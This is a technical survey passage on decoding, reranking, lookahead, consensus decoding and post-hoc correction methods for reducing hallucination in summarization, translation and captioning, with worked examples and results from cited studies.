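### Design rules for constraints

1. **Give every field a truthful way out.** Accept null or "not stated" in each field, include it in every list of permitted values, and do not set a minimum length for lists that may be empty. Instructions about missing data deserve the same care. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of extraction from images, prescribes a row of hash signs for missing text, which is easy to spot. For a missing value from a fixed list, it prescribes the first value on the list unless the schema has a default, and that value could easily pass for a real answer.
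2. **Read some unmasked outputs before writing the constraint.** Any correct answer that the mask would forbid reveals a gap in the rule. If the model usually writes "not mentioned", permit that wording and convert it to null afterwards.
3. **Let the model reason before the mask applies.** Constrain the final record and leave the reasoning free.
4. **Forbid only what the input or the task rules out.** A date field can safely exclude the 35th of March. A list of likely surgeons is unsafe if the document may name someone else.
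5. **Require a quotation beside each important value.** If a constraint limits the quotation to the source's own words, a reader can check the value against a real passage. The quotation field needs a way out too.
6. **Keep schemas small.** Split a form with hundreds of fields into several requests, and treat a record that reaches the length limit as a failure.
7. **Record how much probability the mask removes, if the software shows it.** In the council leader example it removed 0.90, which is a reason to send the record to a person. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the damage to correct "None" answers rose steeply once the mask removed more than about half of the probability at the first token.
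8. **Test on documents that lack the answer as well as on documents that contain it.** Keep the prompt and the stopping rule the same with and without the mask. Count invented values separately from values that the model wrongly left empty, as Ferguson and colleagues do, because a constraint can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

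## Generating several candidates and picking the most faithful

Choosing among candidates requires a way to compare finished texts, but no rule written in advance. In the Harwick example, "town pool" ranked second in the beam, so a different selection method could have returned the faithful sentence without changing the model or the search.

Reranking scores the finished candidates against the source and picks the highest-scoring one. Lookahead does this scoring during the search, by completing each partial text and scoring the result before choosing the next token. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate most similar to the others, without comparing any of them to the source.

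### Reranking with an entailment model

An entailment model is an obvious scorer. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried this on news summaries. For each of the *n* sentences *s*ⱼ in a summary *S*, they took the highest entailment probability *N* that any single sentence *d* of the document gave it, then averaged:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

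Suppose the model gives 0.98 to a sentence about the cost of repairs in Harwick and 0.30 to "The council voted to close the outdoor pool". A summary made of these two sentences scores 0.64, their average. If replacing "outdoor" with "town" raises the second sentence's score to 0.95, the average rises to 0.97 and the faithful summary is picked.

Because the formula averages sentence scores, it can hide a bad sentence. A summary whose sentences score 0.98, 0.98 and 0.30 averages 0.75 and beats a single faithful paraphrase that scores 0.70. The formula also compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time, so it can miss support that is spread across several. For example, "Harwick will close its pool, which needed £400,000 of repairs" draws on both sentences of the news item, and neither implies it alone.

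Falke and colleagues had people judge the correctness of five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. For 107 of the articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, and the summarization model's first choice was incorrect for 42.1 per cent of these. The researchers then reranked the candidates with each of five entailment models. The top-ranked summary was incorrect 28.0 per cent of the time with BERT, the best of the five, and 51.4 per cent of the time with the worst, which was no better than picking at random.

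The final test used another of the five, ESIM, because BERT was not available yet. ESIM had slightly improved the results on the first set (39.3 per cent), but on 100 new articles it raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26 to 29 per cent. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the test shows no benefit but doesn't establish harm. The second task was also harder because ESIM chose among 100 candidates instead of five, and a larger pool has more incorrect texts that a scorer can mistakenly rate highly.

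One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary wrongly said the house was "built for inspection". All five entailment models gave this summary an entailment score of at least 96 per cent, probably because nearly all of its words occur in the article. Only BERT scored the correct alternative higher than this one, at 99 per cent.

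Wan and colleagues replaced the entailment model with a weighted sum of four measures: FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BERTScore against the source. They set the weights by linear regression on human judgments of faithfulness and reranked the ten candidates from a beam search.

### Lookahead

Reranking can only choose from what the search has kept. If the beam dropped the faithful wording at the third token, a scorer that arrives at the end is too late. Lookahead therefore scores the future of each candidate token during the search:

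$$f(y_t) = \log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \cdot \max_{L} h(y_{1:t+l}, x)$$

Here *y*₁:ₜ is the partial text including the candidate token, *L* is a set of possible continuations, *l* is the number of tokens they add, *h* is a faithfulness score and *w* is its weight. In the version that Wan and colleagues tested, each step of the search works as follows.

1. Take the five most probable next tokens for each partial text.
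2. Complete each of the resulting texts to the end by greedy decoding.
3. Score each completed summary with BERTScore against the source.
4. Add *w* times that score to the log-probability of the partial text, and rank by the total.

The search uses the completions only for scoring, then discards them. Greedy decoding gives one completion per token, so the maximum in the formula is taken over a single completion. The maximum matters only when beam search generates the completions.

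In the Harwick example, "outdoor pool" had a log-probability of −1.02 and "town pool" −1.29. If their BERTScores are 0.88 and 0.90, then with *w* = 25, the value used for CNN/DailyMail, the totals are 20.98 and 21.21, so "town pool" is chosen. The weight has to be large because BERTScores differ little between candidates. A BERTScore difference of 0.011 is enough to reverse this ranking at *w* = 25, and 0.005 at *w* = 55, the value used for XSum.

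Most of the improvement depends on completing each summary before scoring it. When Wan and colleagues scored unfinished summaries instead, the DAE error rate for greedy decoding on XSum fell only from 65.4 to 64.1 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for full lookahead.

The next table compares the methods on the 200 XSum articles that people rated. Lookahead and reranking both used a beam width of 10. The times come from a separate speed test on the same dataset, and that test did not include plain beam search.

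| Method | No error | Major error | Informativeness (−100 to 100) | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0% | 43.0% | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 | – |
| Reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 | 3.00 |

Lookahead produced 113 faithful summaries, compared with 87 for beam search. If the two sets are treated as independent, the difference is 13 percentage points, plus or minus 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reranking's gain of 6 points has about the same margin of error and could be due to chance. On CNN/DailyMail, where 98 per cent of the beam search summaries were already error-free, both methods reached 98.5 per cent.

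Annotators also rated the lookahead summaries the most informative on both datasets, although their ROUGE-L was lower than beam search's. Summaries can therefore become more faithful without containing less information, though the annotators agreed only weakly about informativeness.

Compared with greedy decoding, lookahead takes almost eight times as long and reranking takes about twice as long. Reranking with all four measures probably takes longer than that, because the scores published beside the reranking time match those for reranking by BERTScore alone.

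Part of lookahead's gain may come from copying, which raises a summary's BERTScore against the source. Wan and colleagues report that abstractiveness fell by 7 per cent relative to beam search while human-rated faithfulness rose by 30 per cent, though the two percentages come from different scales and can't be compared directly. Users can reduce copying by adding a measure of abstractiveness to *h*. When *h* was three parts BERTScore and one part abstractiveness, the summaries copied less and lost only a little faithfulness.

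### Choosing by a metric inflates that metric

Reranking improved automatic scores far more than human ratings. FactCC, one of the four measures used to choose among the candidates, rose from 23.0 to 40.1 on XSum, while the share of summaries that people found free of errors rose from 43.5 to 49.5 per cent. Wan and colleagues also reranked the same candidates by one measure at a time and showed that an improvement on one measure may carry over only slightly to the others.

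| Candidates chosen by | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (plain beam search) | 23.0 | 63.5% | 37.1 |
| FactCC | **41.9** | 63.5% | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | **50.8%** | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4% | **41.2** |
| BERTScore against the source | 22.1 | 56.3% | 38.0 |
| All four combined | **40.1** | **51.5%** | **40.1** |

Bold figures are for measures used to choose the candidate. Choosing by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score and left the other two measures unchanged. Choosing by BERTScore cut DAE errors by seven points, which is better evidence of a real gain because DAE wasn't used to choose. Choosing by the combined score improved every measure in the table, but this is weaker evidence because the combined score includes all of them.

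A little statistics explains the pattern. Suppose a metric *M* and true faithfulness *Q* both follow a normal distribution among the candidates, with a correlation of *r*. The highest of ten independent draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the candidate with the highest *M* gives

$$\text{gain in } M = 1.54\,\sigma_M, \qquad \text{gain in } Q = 1.54\,r\,\sigma_Q$$

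If *r* is zero, the metric still rises by 1.54 standard deviations, but the summaries are no better. The combined score had a correlation of 0.37 with human judgments on a separate test set. If *r* were 0.37, the real gain would be about 0.57 standard deviations. However, that correlation was measured across summaries of different articles by different systems, so it may not hold among ten similar candidates for one article.

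### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Every scorer so far needs a model that can judge support. Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs only a measure of similarity between two texts, called the utility *u*. It draws *n* candidates from the model and returns the one with the highest average similarity to all of them:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{s_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(s_i, s_j)$$

The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the candidates represent what a good output might look like, the one closest to them all has the lowest expected loss.

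A model might generate four candidate translations of one sentence, labelled A to D. A, B and C express the same content in different words and have a similarity of 0.6 to one another. D is an unrelated sentence, such as the warning about driving and machines that replaced a line of the Koran in an earlier example, and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
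| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.325 |

D loses even if it is the most probable of the four. A, B and C tie here because the example gives them identical similarities, but real scores would rarely tie.

Müller and Sennrich tested this on a German–English model trained on medical texts, with 100 samples per sentence. On unfamiliar kinds of text, minimum Bayes risk decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search, and it scored better overall on two of the four kinds. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it shared almost no character sequences with the reference, so the result covers wholly unrelated output but not single invented details.

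The method was also less affected by flawed training data. In the experiment described earlier, copied training examples turned about half of the beam search output into copies, but consensus kept the share below 10 per cent. However, consensus never beat beam search on familiar text.

The choice of utility affects the length of the output. German–French translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a utility that rewarded precision and 20.9 with one that rewarded recall, compared with 20.2 for the references. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 100 samples need up to 10,000 comparisons. That is practical with a word-overlap score, but a language-model judge would need a lot of compute.

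### When most candidates share the same invention

Consensus filters out unrelated text because each unrelated sentence usually differs from the other candidates. It may not filter out an invented detail, since several candidates can share it. If A, B and C all include "outdoor pool" and D is the only faithful candidate, the calculation in the table is the same and D is still rejected.

The threshold depends on the utility. In the earlier football example, the model gave "midfielder" a probability of 0.35, three other positions 0.53 between them, and no mention of a position 0.12. Suppose the summaries are otherwise identical, with ten words if they name a position and nine if they don't, and the utility is ROUGE-L. Two summaries with different positions then have a similarity of 0.9, and a summary with a position has a similarity of 0.947 to one without. Over many samples, the expected scores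 are

$$\text{midfielder: } 0.35 + 0.12\times 0.947 + 0.53\times 0.9 = 0.941$$

$$\text{no mention: } 0.12 + 0.88\times 0.947 = 0.954$$

Greedy decoding and beam search would both output "midfielder", but consensus selects a summary that omits the position, because it conflicts with none of the others. Once the model assigns "midfielder" a probability above 0.48, consensus selects "midfielder" too. Consensus therefore helps when the model's inventions vary from sample to sample, but it reinforces an invention that the model makes about half the time or more.

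Pooling candidates from several models might help, since different models may not invent the same thing. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, found that combining models improved translation, and that the improvement was larger when the models' outputs were more diverse. The evidence on hallucination is weaker. On XSum, an ensemble of four fine-tuned models scored 32.9 on FactCC when combined one way and 27.4 when combined another, against 27.5 for a single conventionally trained model.

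Combining models also requires more computation. With four models and 20 candidates from each, comparing every candidate with every other takes 6,400 comparisons, while comparing candidates only with those from the same model takes 1,600.

### Two ceilings on selection

Selection can succeed only if the pool contains a faithful candidate and the scorer recognises it.

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, give a clear example in which every candidate was wrong. The source article reported that a 78-year-old man died after a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams. All five candidates from an ordinary beam search said that Williams had died, differing only in endings such as "police say" and "according to reports". No reranker could have corrected the error by choosing among these candidates, and a consensus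 check would have wrongly supported it because they all agreed.

Their own method is a form of lookahead that scores completions with an entailment model. When used during the search, it led to summaries in which a man had died and Williams was at fault or under investigation. On 50 articles, the average human rating of faithfulness rose only slightly, from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5.

A larger and more varied pool of candidates helps up to a point. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) generated 77 summaries per article by beam search and several kinds of sampling. They chose the one with the smallest share of names and quantities missing from the article, using the model's probability to break ties. On XSum, 52.5 per cent of ordinary beam search summaries contained at least one such item, compared with 21.5 per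 cent of the chosen summaries. For the articles in that 21.5 per cent, all 77 candidates contained at least one. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate fell from 3.9 per cent to almost zero.

A summary can be unfaithful even when all its names and quantities occur in the article. Annotators who checked summaries from CNN/DailyMail found that about 10 per cent of the names and quantities that occurred in the article were used in the wrong context. They also found that a reader could infer about 29 per cent of those that did not occur in it. When entailment was used to choose from the same 77 XSum candidates, 55.0 per cent of the chosen summaries contained a name or quantity that was not in the article, slightly more than with plain beam search.

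Small language models may be no better as scorers. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports that several did little better than chance when prompted to pick the more faithful summary, so its system does not score faithfulness by prompting a model. The larger judges of 2026 did much better at comparing pairs of summaries in the experiment described earlier.

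A developer can find out whether the scorer or the candidate pool is the main limit by having people rate every candidate for a small sample of documents. In the ratings from Falke and colleagues, 107 articles had both faithful and unfaithful candidates. The original first choice was wrong for 45 of them, and a perfect scorer would have corrected all 45. BERT reduced the number to 30, achieving a third of the possible gain. In such a case, improving the scorer is the priority, because a wider beam would mostly add more unfaithful texts that the existing scorer rates too highly. If most pools contain no faithful candidate, more varied candidates or lookahead would help more.

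### Disagreement among candidates as a warning

Even when no candidate is good enough, the pool can show that an output needs checking. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer *y*\* from the beam's candidates *b*ᵢ. They weight each candidate by its share *w*ᵢ of the beam's total probability and add up the dissimilarities:

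$$U(y^*) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model is asked to name the Harwick council leader and gives "Hale" a probability of 0.5, "Hart" 0.3 and "Zimmer" 0.1. The weights are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. If different names have a similarity of zero, the uncertainty of "Hale" is 0.44.

The usual alternative to beam search is sampling, but for very short answers 30 to 50 per cent of the samples were duplicates. Across six models and six sets of questions, beam candidates worked better than samples for detecting poor answers. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.21 to 0.25 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens.

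Daheim and colleagues found the opposite for translation. They used the average similarity among candidates to decide when a system should abstain, which worked with sampled candidates but failed completely with beam candidates from a single model. Length probably explains much of the difference. Beam candidates for a one-word answer are different answers, but those for a sentence often make the same claim with different endings, as with the five reports of Williams's death. Agreement among beam candidates is therefore a poor sign that a long text is faithful.

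### Guided search with a supplied passage

Systems that answer from a retrieved passage can apply the same ideas, using the passage to judge whether an answer is supported. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes several methods in which an outside verifier guides beam search, including Deductive Beam Search, which checks whether a chain of reasoning is consistent.

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, designed a search specifically for faithfulness to supplied knowledge *k*. It looks for the text that maximises the model's probability multiplied by a classifier's estimate *f* that the knowledge supports it:

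$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x)\, f(y, k)$$

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds the most probable next tokens, scores the result and updates the average score of each earlier token on that branch. After a fixed number of rounds, it chooses the next token it visited most often and starts again from there.

Wan and colleagues had to complete every text because their measures do not work on fragments. KCTS avoids this by training its classifier on fragments. In the training data, every token is labeled 1 until the first hallucinated one, and 0 from there on. If "outdoor" is the first hallucinated word in "The council voted to close the outdoor pool", the first six words get 1 and "outdoor pool" gets 0. To make examples without human annotators, Choi and colleagues cut off a correct reply partway, swapped the knowledge for an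 unrelated passage and had a language model finish the reply at a high temperature.

The method was tested on summaries and on conversations that came with the correct passage. A real retrieval system sometimes fetches the wrong passage, and this kind of search would then favour text that is faithful to the wrong passage.

### Training a model to make the better choice itself

A team that generates many texts can pay for selection once, during training. Wan and colleagues did this by distillation. They ran reranking or lookahead over the XSum training articles and used the resulting summaries *y*_gen as additional targets beside the human references *y*:

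$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{XE}(y', y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{XE}(y', y_{\text{gen}})$$

*L*_XE is the usual training loss, which is low when the student model's predictions *y*′ give the target a high probability, and λ was 1. The student then uses plain greedy decoding.

| Method | DAE errors | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ordinary training | 65.4% | 36.2 | 0.39 |
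| Reranking | 56.3% | 36.5 | 0.77 |
| Student of reranking | 58.8% | 36.6 | 0.47 |
| Lookahead | 52.5% | 35.9 | 3.00 |
| Student of lookahead | 58.0% | 36.5 | 0.49 |

The student trained to imitate reranking kept almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the student trained to imitate lookahead kept a little over half. Generating the lookahead summaries and training the student took about 15 hours on eight GPUs. The student saves 2.5 seconds per summary, so it recovers that computing time after roughly 170,000 summaries. Reranking is much faster than lookahead, so its student takes about 770,000 summaries to do the same.

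Five rounds of reranking the student's own candidates and retraining lowered the error rate measured by DAE to 45.9 per cent, but ROUGE-L fell to 33.6. Nobody rated the students' summaries by hand or measured how much they copied from the source, so the later rounds may partly have taught the model to copy.

Ye and colleagues instead train on comparisons, using the pairs of nearly identical summaries described earlier. To decide which summary in each pair is more faithful, they use two measures that take little compute, one of similarity to the source and one of entailment. They leave out pairs on which the two measures disagree, which made up 29 to 37 per cent of pairs on XSum. They then train on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other.

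They evaluated the result with AlignScore, which was not used in the labelling. On XSum, the score rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, from 86.1 to 88.7 for LLaMA 3.2 3B and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The two newer models started with higher scores and gained less. AlignScore is based on entailment, as is one of the two labelling measures, so it may miss some of the same errors.

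Training on one measure alone sometimes made results worse. LLaMA's AlignScore fell to 84.3 when it was trained on pairs of beam search and greedy outputs using only the entailment measure. Adding the second measure and discarding pairs on which the two disagreed raised the score to 87.1.

A reader might not always prefer the more faithful summaries. When GPT-4o mini judged overall quality on XSum, it chose the newly trained LLaMA's summaries over the original model's only 42 per cent of the time. It tended to choose summaries with more detail, while the trained models had learned to leave out details they might get wrong.

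## Correcting the text afterwards, compared with constraining it

The methods described so far either steer the model as it writes or choose among several finished texts. Post-hoc correction edits one finished text. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual design as a pair of models, a critic that gives feedback on a response and a second model that uses the feedback to refine it.

Suppose the critic compares "The council voted to close the outdoor pool" with the Harwick news item and flags "outdoor". The second model can delete the word, replace it with "swimming", which is in the source, or rewrite the sentence as "The council is closing the town's pool". If the critic flags whole sentences instead of words, deleting the sentence also removes the news of the closure, which the source supports.

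### Early correctors and the comparison with PINOCCHIO

The first correctors were models trained only to correct text. In 2020, Cao and co-authors trained one to undo errors, such as swapped names and dates, that they had inserted into reference summaries. In the same year, Dong and co-authors replaced names and numbers in summaries with spans that a question-answering model picked from the source. Neural Path Hunter, which Dziri and co-authors published in 2021, corrects dialogue by marking suspect names in a reply and looking for replacements in a knowledge graph. Replacing names helps when the model has named the wrong person or place, but it can't repair a pure addition, such as the arrests that BART added to a report of a fire, because the source has nothing to put in their place.

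A corrector by Zhu and co-authors (2021) instead rewrites the summary using facts extracted from the article. King and colleagues compared it with PINOCCHIO, their beam search that blocks suspect tokens. They found that the corrector had changed 594 of about 11,300 XSum summaries by a model called UniLM, or 5 per cent. In a sample of 100 changes, improvements outnumbered deteriorations by 15. At that rate, all 594 changes would give a net gain of about 89 summaries, less than 1 per cent of the test set. King and colleagues put PINOCCHIO's gain at about 8.5 per cent.

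The result favours blocking, but it is weak evidence against correction in general. PINOCCHIO worked with BART, not UniLM, and the two models may make different errors. The corrector's main weakness was that it made few changes. Even if all 594 had been improvements, the gain would have been only 5 per cent. That count leaves out 579 summaries in which the corrector seems only to have cut off the ending, although a cut can remove an unsupported detail. The results of one corrector from 2021 are also poor evidence of how well large language models work as editors.

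### Language models that check and revise

A general language model can check and correct a draft without special training. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes RARR as a method that retrieves evidence for the claims in a draft and makes minimal edits to the unsupported ones. RARR needs only the text, so it also works with closed commercial models. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them separately from the draft, and then revises. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that those answers still come from the same model's memory. Huang also cites earlier tests on reasoning tasks, which found that a second attempt without outside feedback can preserve errors or introduce new ones.

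Output that has to stick to a document should be checked against that document, because a web search could confirm details the document doesn't support.

An editor can also improve a draft's support by changing its intended meaning. Huang cites a test in which RARR and a trained editor, EFEC, received the same drafts and evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC preserved the draft's original intent in only 16 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for RARR.

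*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used internal signals from Llama 2 7B to check 450 of its outputs, then asked the same model to revise them. Feedback about particular tokens reduced hallucination more than feedback about the whole output did.

Correction can reduce hallucination even when the signal used to detect it is rough. *OSCAR* (2026) corrects spans in the output of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. On RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages, it cut the amount of hallucinated text by 41 per cent. Its detection signal scored only 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

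### Delete, replace or rewrite

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the three kinds of repair on RAGTruth. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses, and the system split the flagged responses into 7,926 claims. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The system sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 for repair.

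In one case, the source reported that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, and the response added that she had been arrested on March 26. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the supported part. Replacement inserted the source's sentence about the possible prison term. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

The system rejected any rewrite that contained a name, date or number absent from the source, then ran the verifier again on the rest. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. When a rewrite failed, the system tried a sentence from the source instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. The table gives the verdicts of two of the three judge models.

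| Repair | Claims kept | Still judged hallucinated (Qwen) | Still judged hallucinated (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion did best on this measure, partly because a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because all three judges produced the same ranking but were far too strict. Of the responses that people had marked as clean, Qwen passed only 26 per cent and Llama 22 per cent.

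The measure can count a claim as kept even when its replacement is about something else, as when the replacement method swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a source sentence about the menu.

The system also changed 83.5 per cent of the 176 responses that the detector had flagged but annotators had marked as clean. Deletion left 75 per cent of their text on average, and rewriting left 90 per cent. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the verifier clearly flagged too many claims. It caught 86 per cent of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27 per cent of the supported ones, so only 40 per cent of its flags were right.

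### Damage to claims that were already right

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tracked individual claims through the correction process. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked each claim against passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims in up to three rounds. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval methods.

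They then audited all 606 first-round flags by hand, and a doctor confirmed the real errors. Only 284 flags, or 47 per cent, were real contradictions of the guidelines. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest concerned claims that matched another source or another version of a guideline. Many flags concerned the same claim, so the next table counts each claim once.

| Result of correction | Real errors | Claims flagged by mistake |
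|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a safer claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Correction fully repaired 64 per cent of the real errors and spoiled 20 per cent of the claims flagged by mistake. It had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the researchers traced in the final answers.

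Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7 per cent of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors in claims the verifier still objected to. Based on the doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims, an estimated 3.2 per cent of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. On that estimate, the verifier caught 284 of 736 wrong claims, or 39 per cent, with a margin of error from 23 to 75 per cent. The errors it missed in the sample were small but specific, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

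A single run of the check flagged 36 to 41 per cent of the 59 known errors, and three runs together flagged 71 to 80 per cent. A second verifier, GPT-5.4, also helped to show which claims a person should check. Of the 11 claims that the first verifier accepted but GPT-5.4 disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 on which the two models agreed.

### What the detector's errors do to a pipeline

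Suppose a system produces 1,000 sentences, 100 of them unsupported. A detector with 80 per cent recall flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 45 of the 900 supported sentences. Only 64 per cent of its 125 flags are correct, even though it misclassifies just 65 of the 1,000 sentences.

The effect on the reader depends on what happens to the flagged sentences. For rewriting, the next table uses the rates from the cardiology test, in which the editor fixed 64 per cent of the real errors it received and spoiled 20 per cent of the correct sentences.

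| Action on the 125 flagged sentences | Unsupported sentences left | Cost to supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 45 lost |
| Rewrite | 20 missed + 29 not fixed + 9 new = 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 9 spoiled |
| Send to a person who corrects every error | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | none, but someone reads 125 sentences |

Rewriting removes fewer than half of the errors, although the detector finds four-fifths of them. In general, if a share *b* of the sentences is unsupported, the share left after rewriting is

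$$b\,(1-Rr) + (1-b)\,Fh$$

where *R* is the detector's recall, *F* its false-alarm rate, *r* the share of flagged errors that the editor fixes and *h* the share of wrongly flagged sentences that it spoils. Rewriting reduces errors only if

$$\frac{b}{1-b} > \frac{Fh}{Rr}$$

With the figures above, *b* has to exceed 1.9 per cent for the pipeline to reduce the number of unsupported sentences. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences were unsupported at the start, the pipeline would leave about 15. The claim verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested flagged 27 per cent of supported claims, which would raise the break-even point to about 9 per cent.

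A detector's precision in a published test can therefore be misleading. The detector that selected responses in that experiment had a recall of 78.5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Because 35 per cent of the responses contained hallucinations, 81 per cent of its flags were correct. If only 10 per cent had contained them, fewer than half of its flags would have been correct.

### Detecting and replacing translations

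A translation system can discard a flagged translation and translate the source sentence again. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) measured the model's own confidence by dividing each translation's log-probability by its length, and flagged roughly the lowest 0.4 per cent. For each flagged translation, they generated ten alternatives while randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that a quality-estimation model scored highest.

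In a test on 200 flagged German–English translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33 to 85 per cent and hallucinations fell to a third of their original number. Most of the hallucinations were thus chance errors that the model did not make on every attempt. The hardest to fix were those unrelated to the source text, which probably draw on passages the model saw repeatedly in training. Almost all the translations that were correct at the start stayed correct. A false alarm does little harm, because the system usually replaces one good translation with another.

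Guerreiro and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was largely detached from the source or repeated itself abnormally. A wrong name counted as an ordinary error, so the result doesn't show that low probability reveals single invented details. Such a detail can be more probable than the faithful wording, as "outdoor pool" was.

A team can also use detection and replacement to train the model, so that it needs neither step afterwards. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) did this with ALMA-7B-R, a language model for translation, in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*.

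1. They translated 2 to 10 million English sentences into each of five languages.
2. An automatic detector picked out the hallucinated translations, from 673 in German to 8,470 in Chinese.
3. For each of these, the model produced 40 new candidates, and a measure of similarity in meaning to the source chose one.
4. They trained the model to prefer the replacement to the hallucination.

| System | Hallucinated translations |
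|---|---|
| Original model | 0.127% |
| After training | 0.005% |
| Original model with detection and replacement at each use | 0.002% |

Out of a million translations, that would be 1,270, 50 and 20. Training alone removes 96 per cent of the hallucinations, and the user no longer waits for a detector or a second translation. Training only on these pairs lowered general translation quality slightly, but mixing in ordinary preference data recovered most of the loss. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, the hallucination rate fell from 0.273 to 0.030 per cent.

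The same detector selected the training pairs and measured the result, which may overstate how well both methods work. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold so that it flagged more translations, training reduced the hallucination rate from 1.07 to 0.27 per cent, a drop of 75 per cent instead of 96.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA 3.1 8B on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations on the test set, to 57. Preference training based on detector-guided revisions reduced them to 15, about half the original model's count.

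### One detector, used during the search or afterwards

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison than the one with PINOCCHIO, because both approaches use the same detector. The detector estimates whether each object mentioned in an image caption is really in the picture. In the guided search, the model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens, keeps the one with the best detector score and continues from there. In the post-editing version, the detector marks suspect objects in a finished caption and GPT-5 removes them.

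The table shows the percentage of 500 captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Greedy decoding, then editing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

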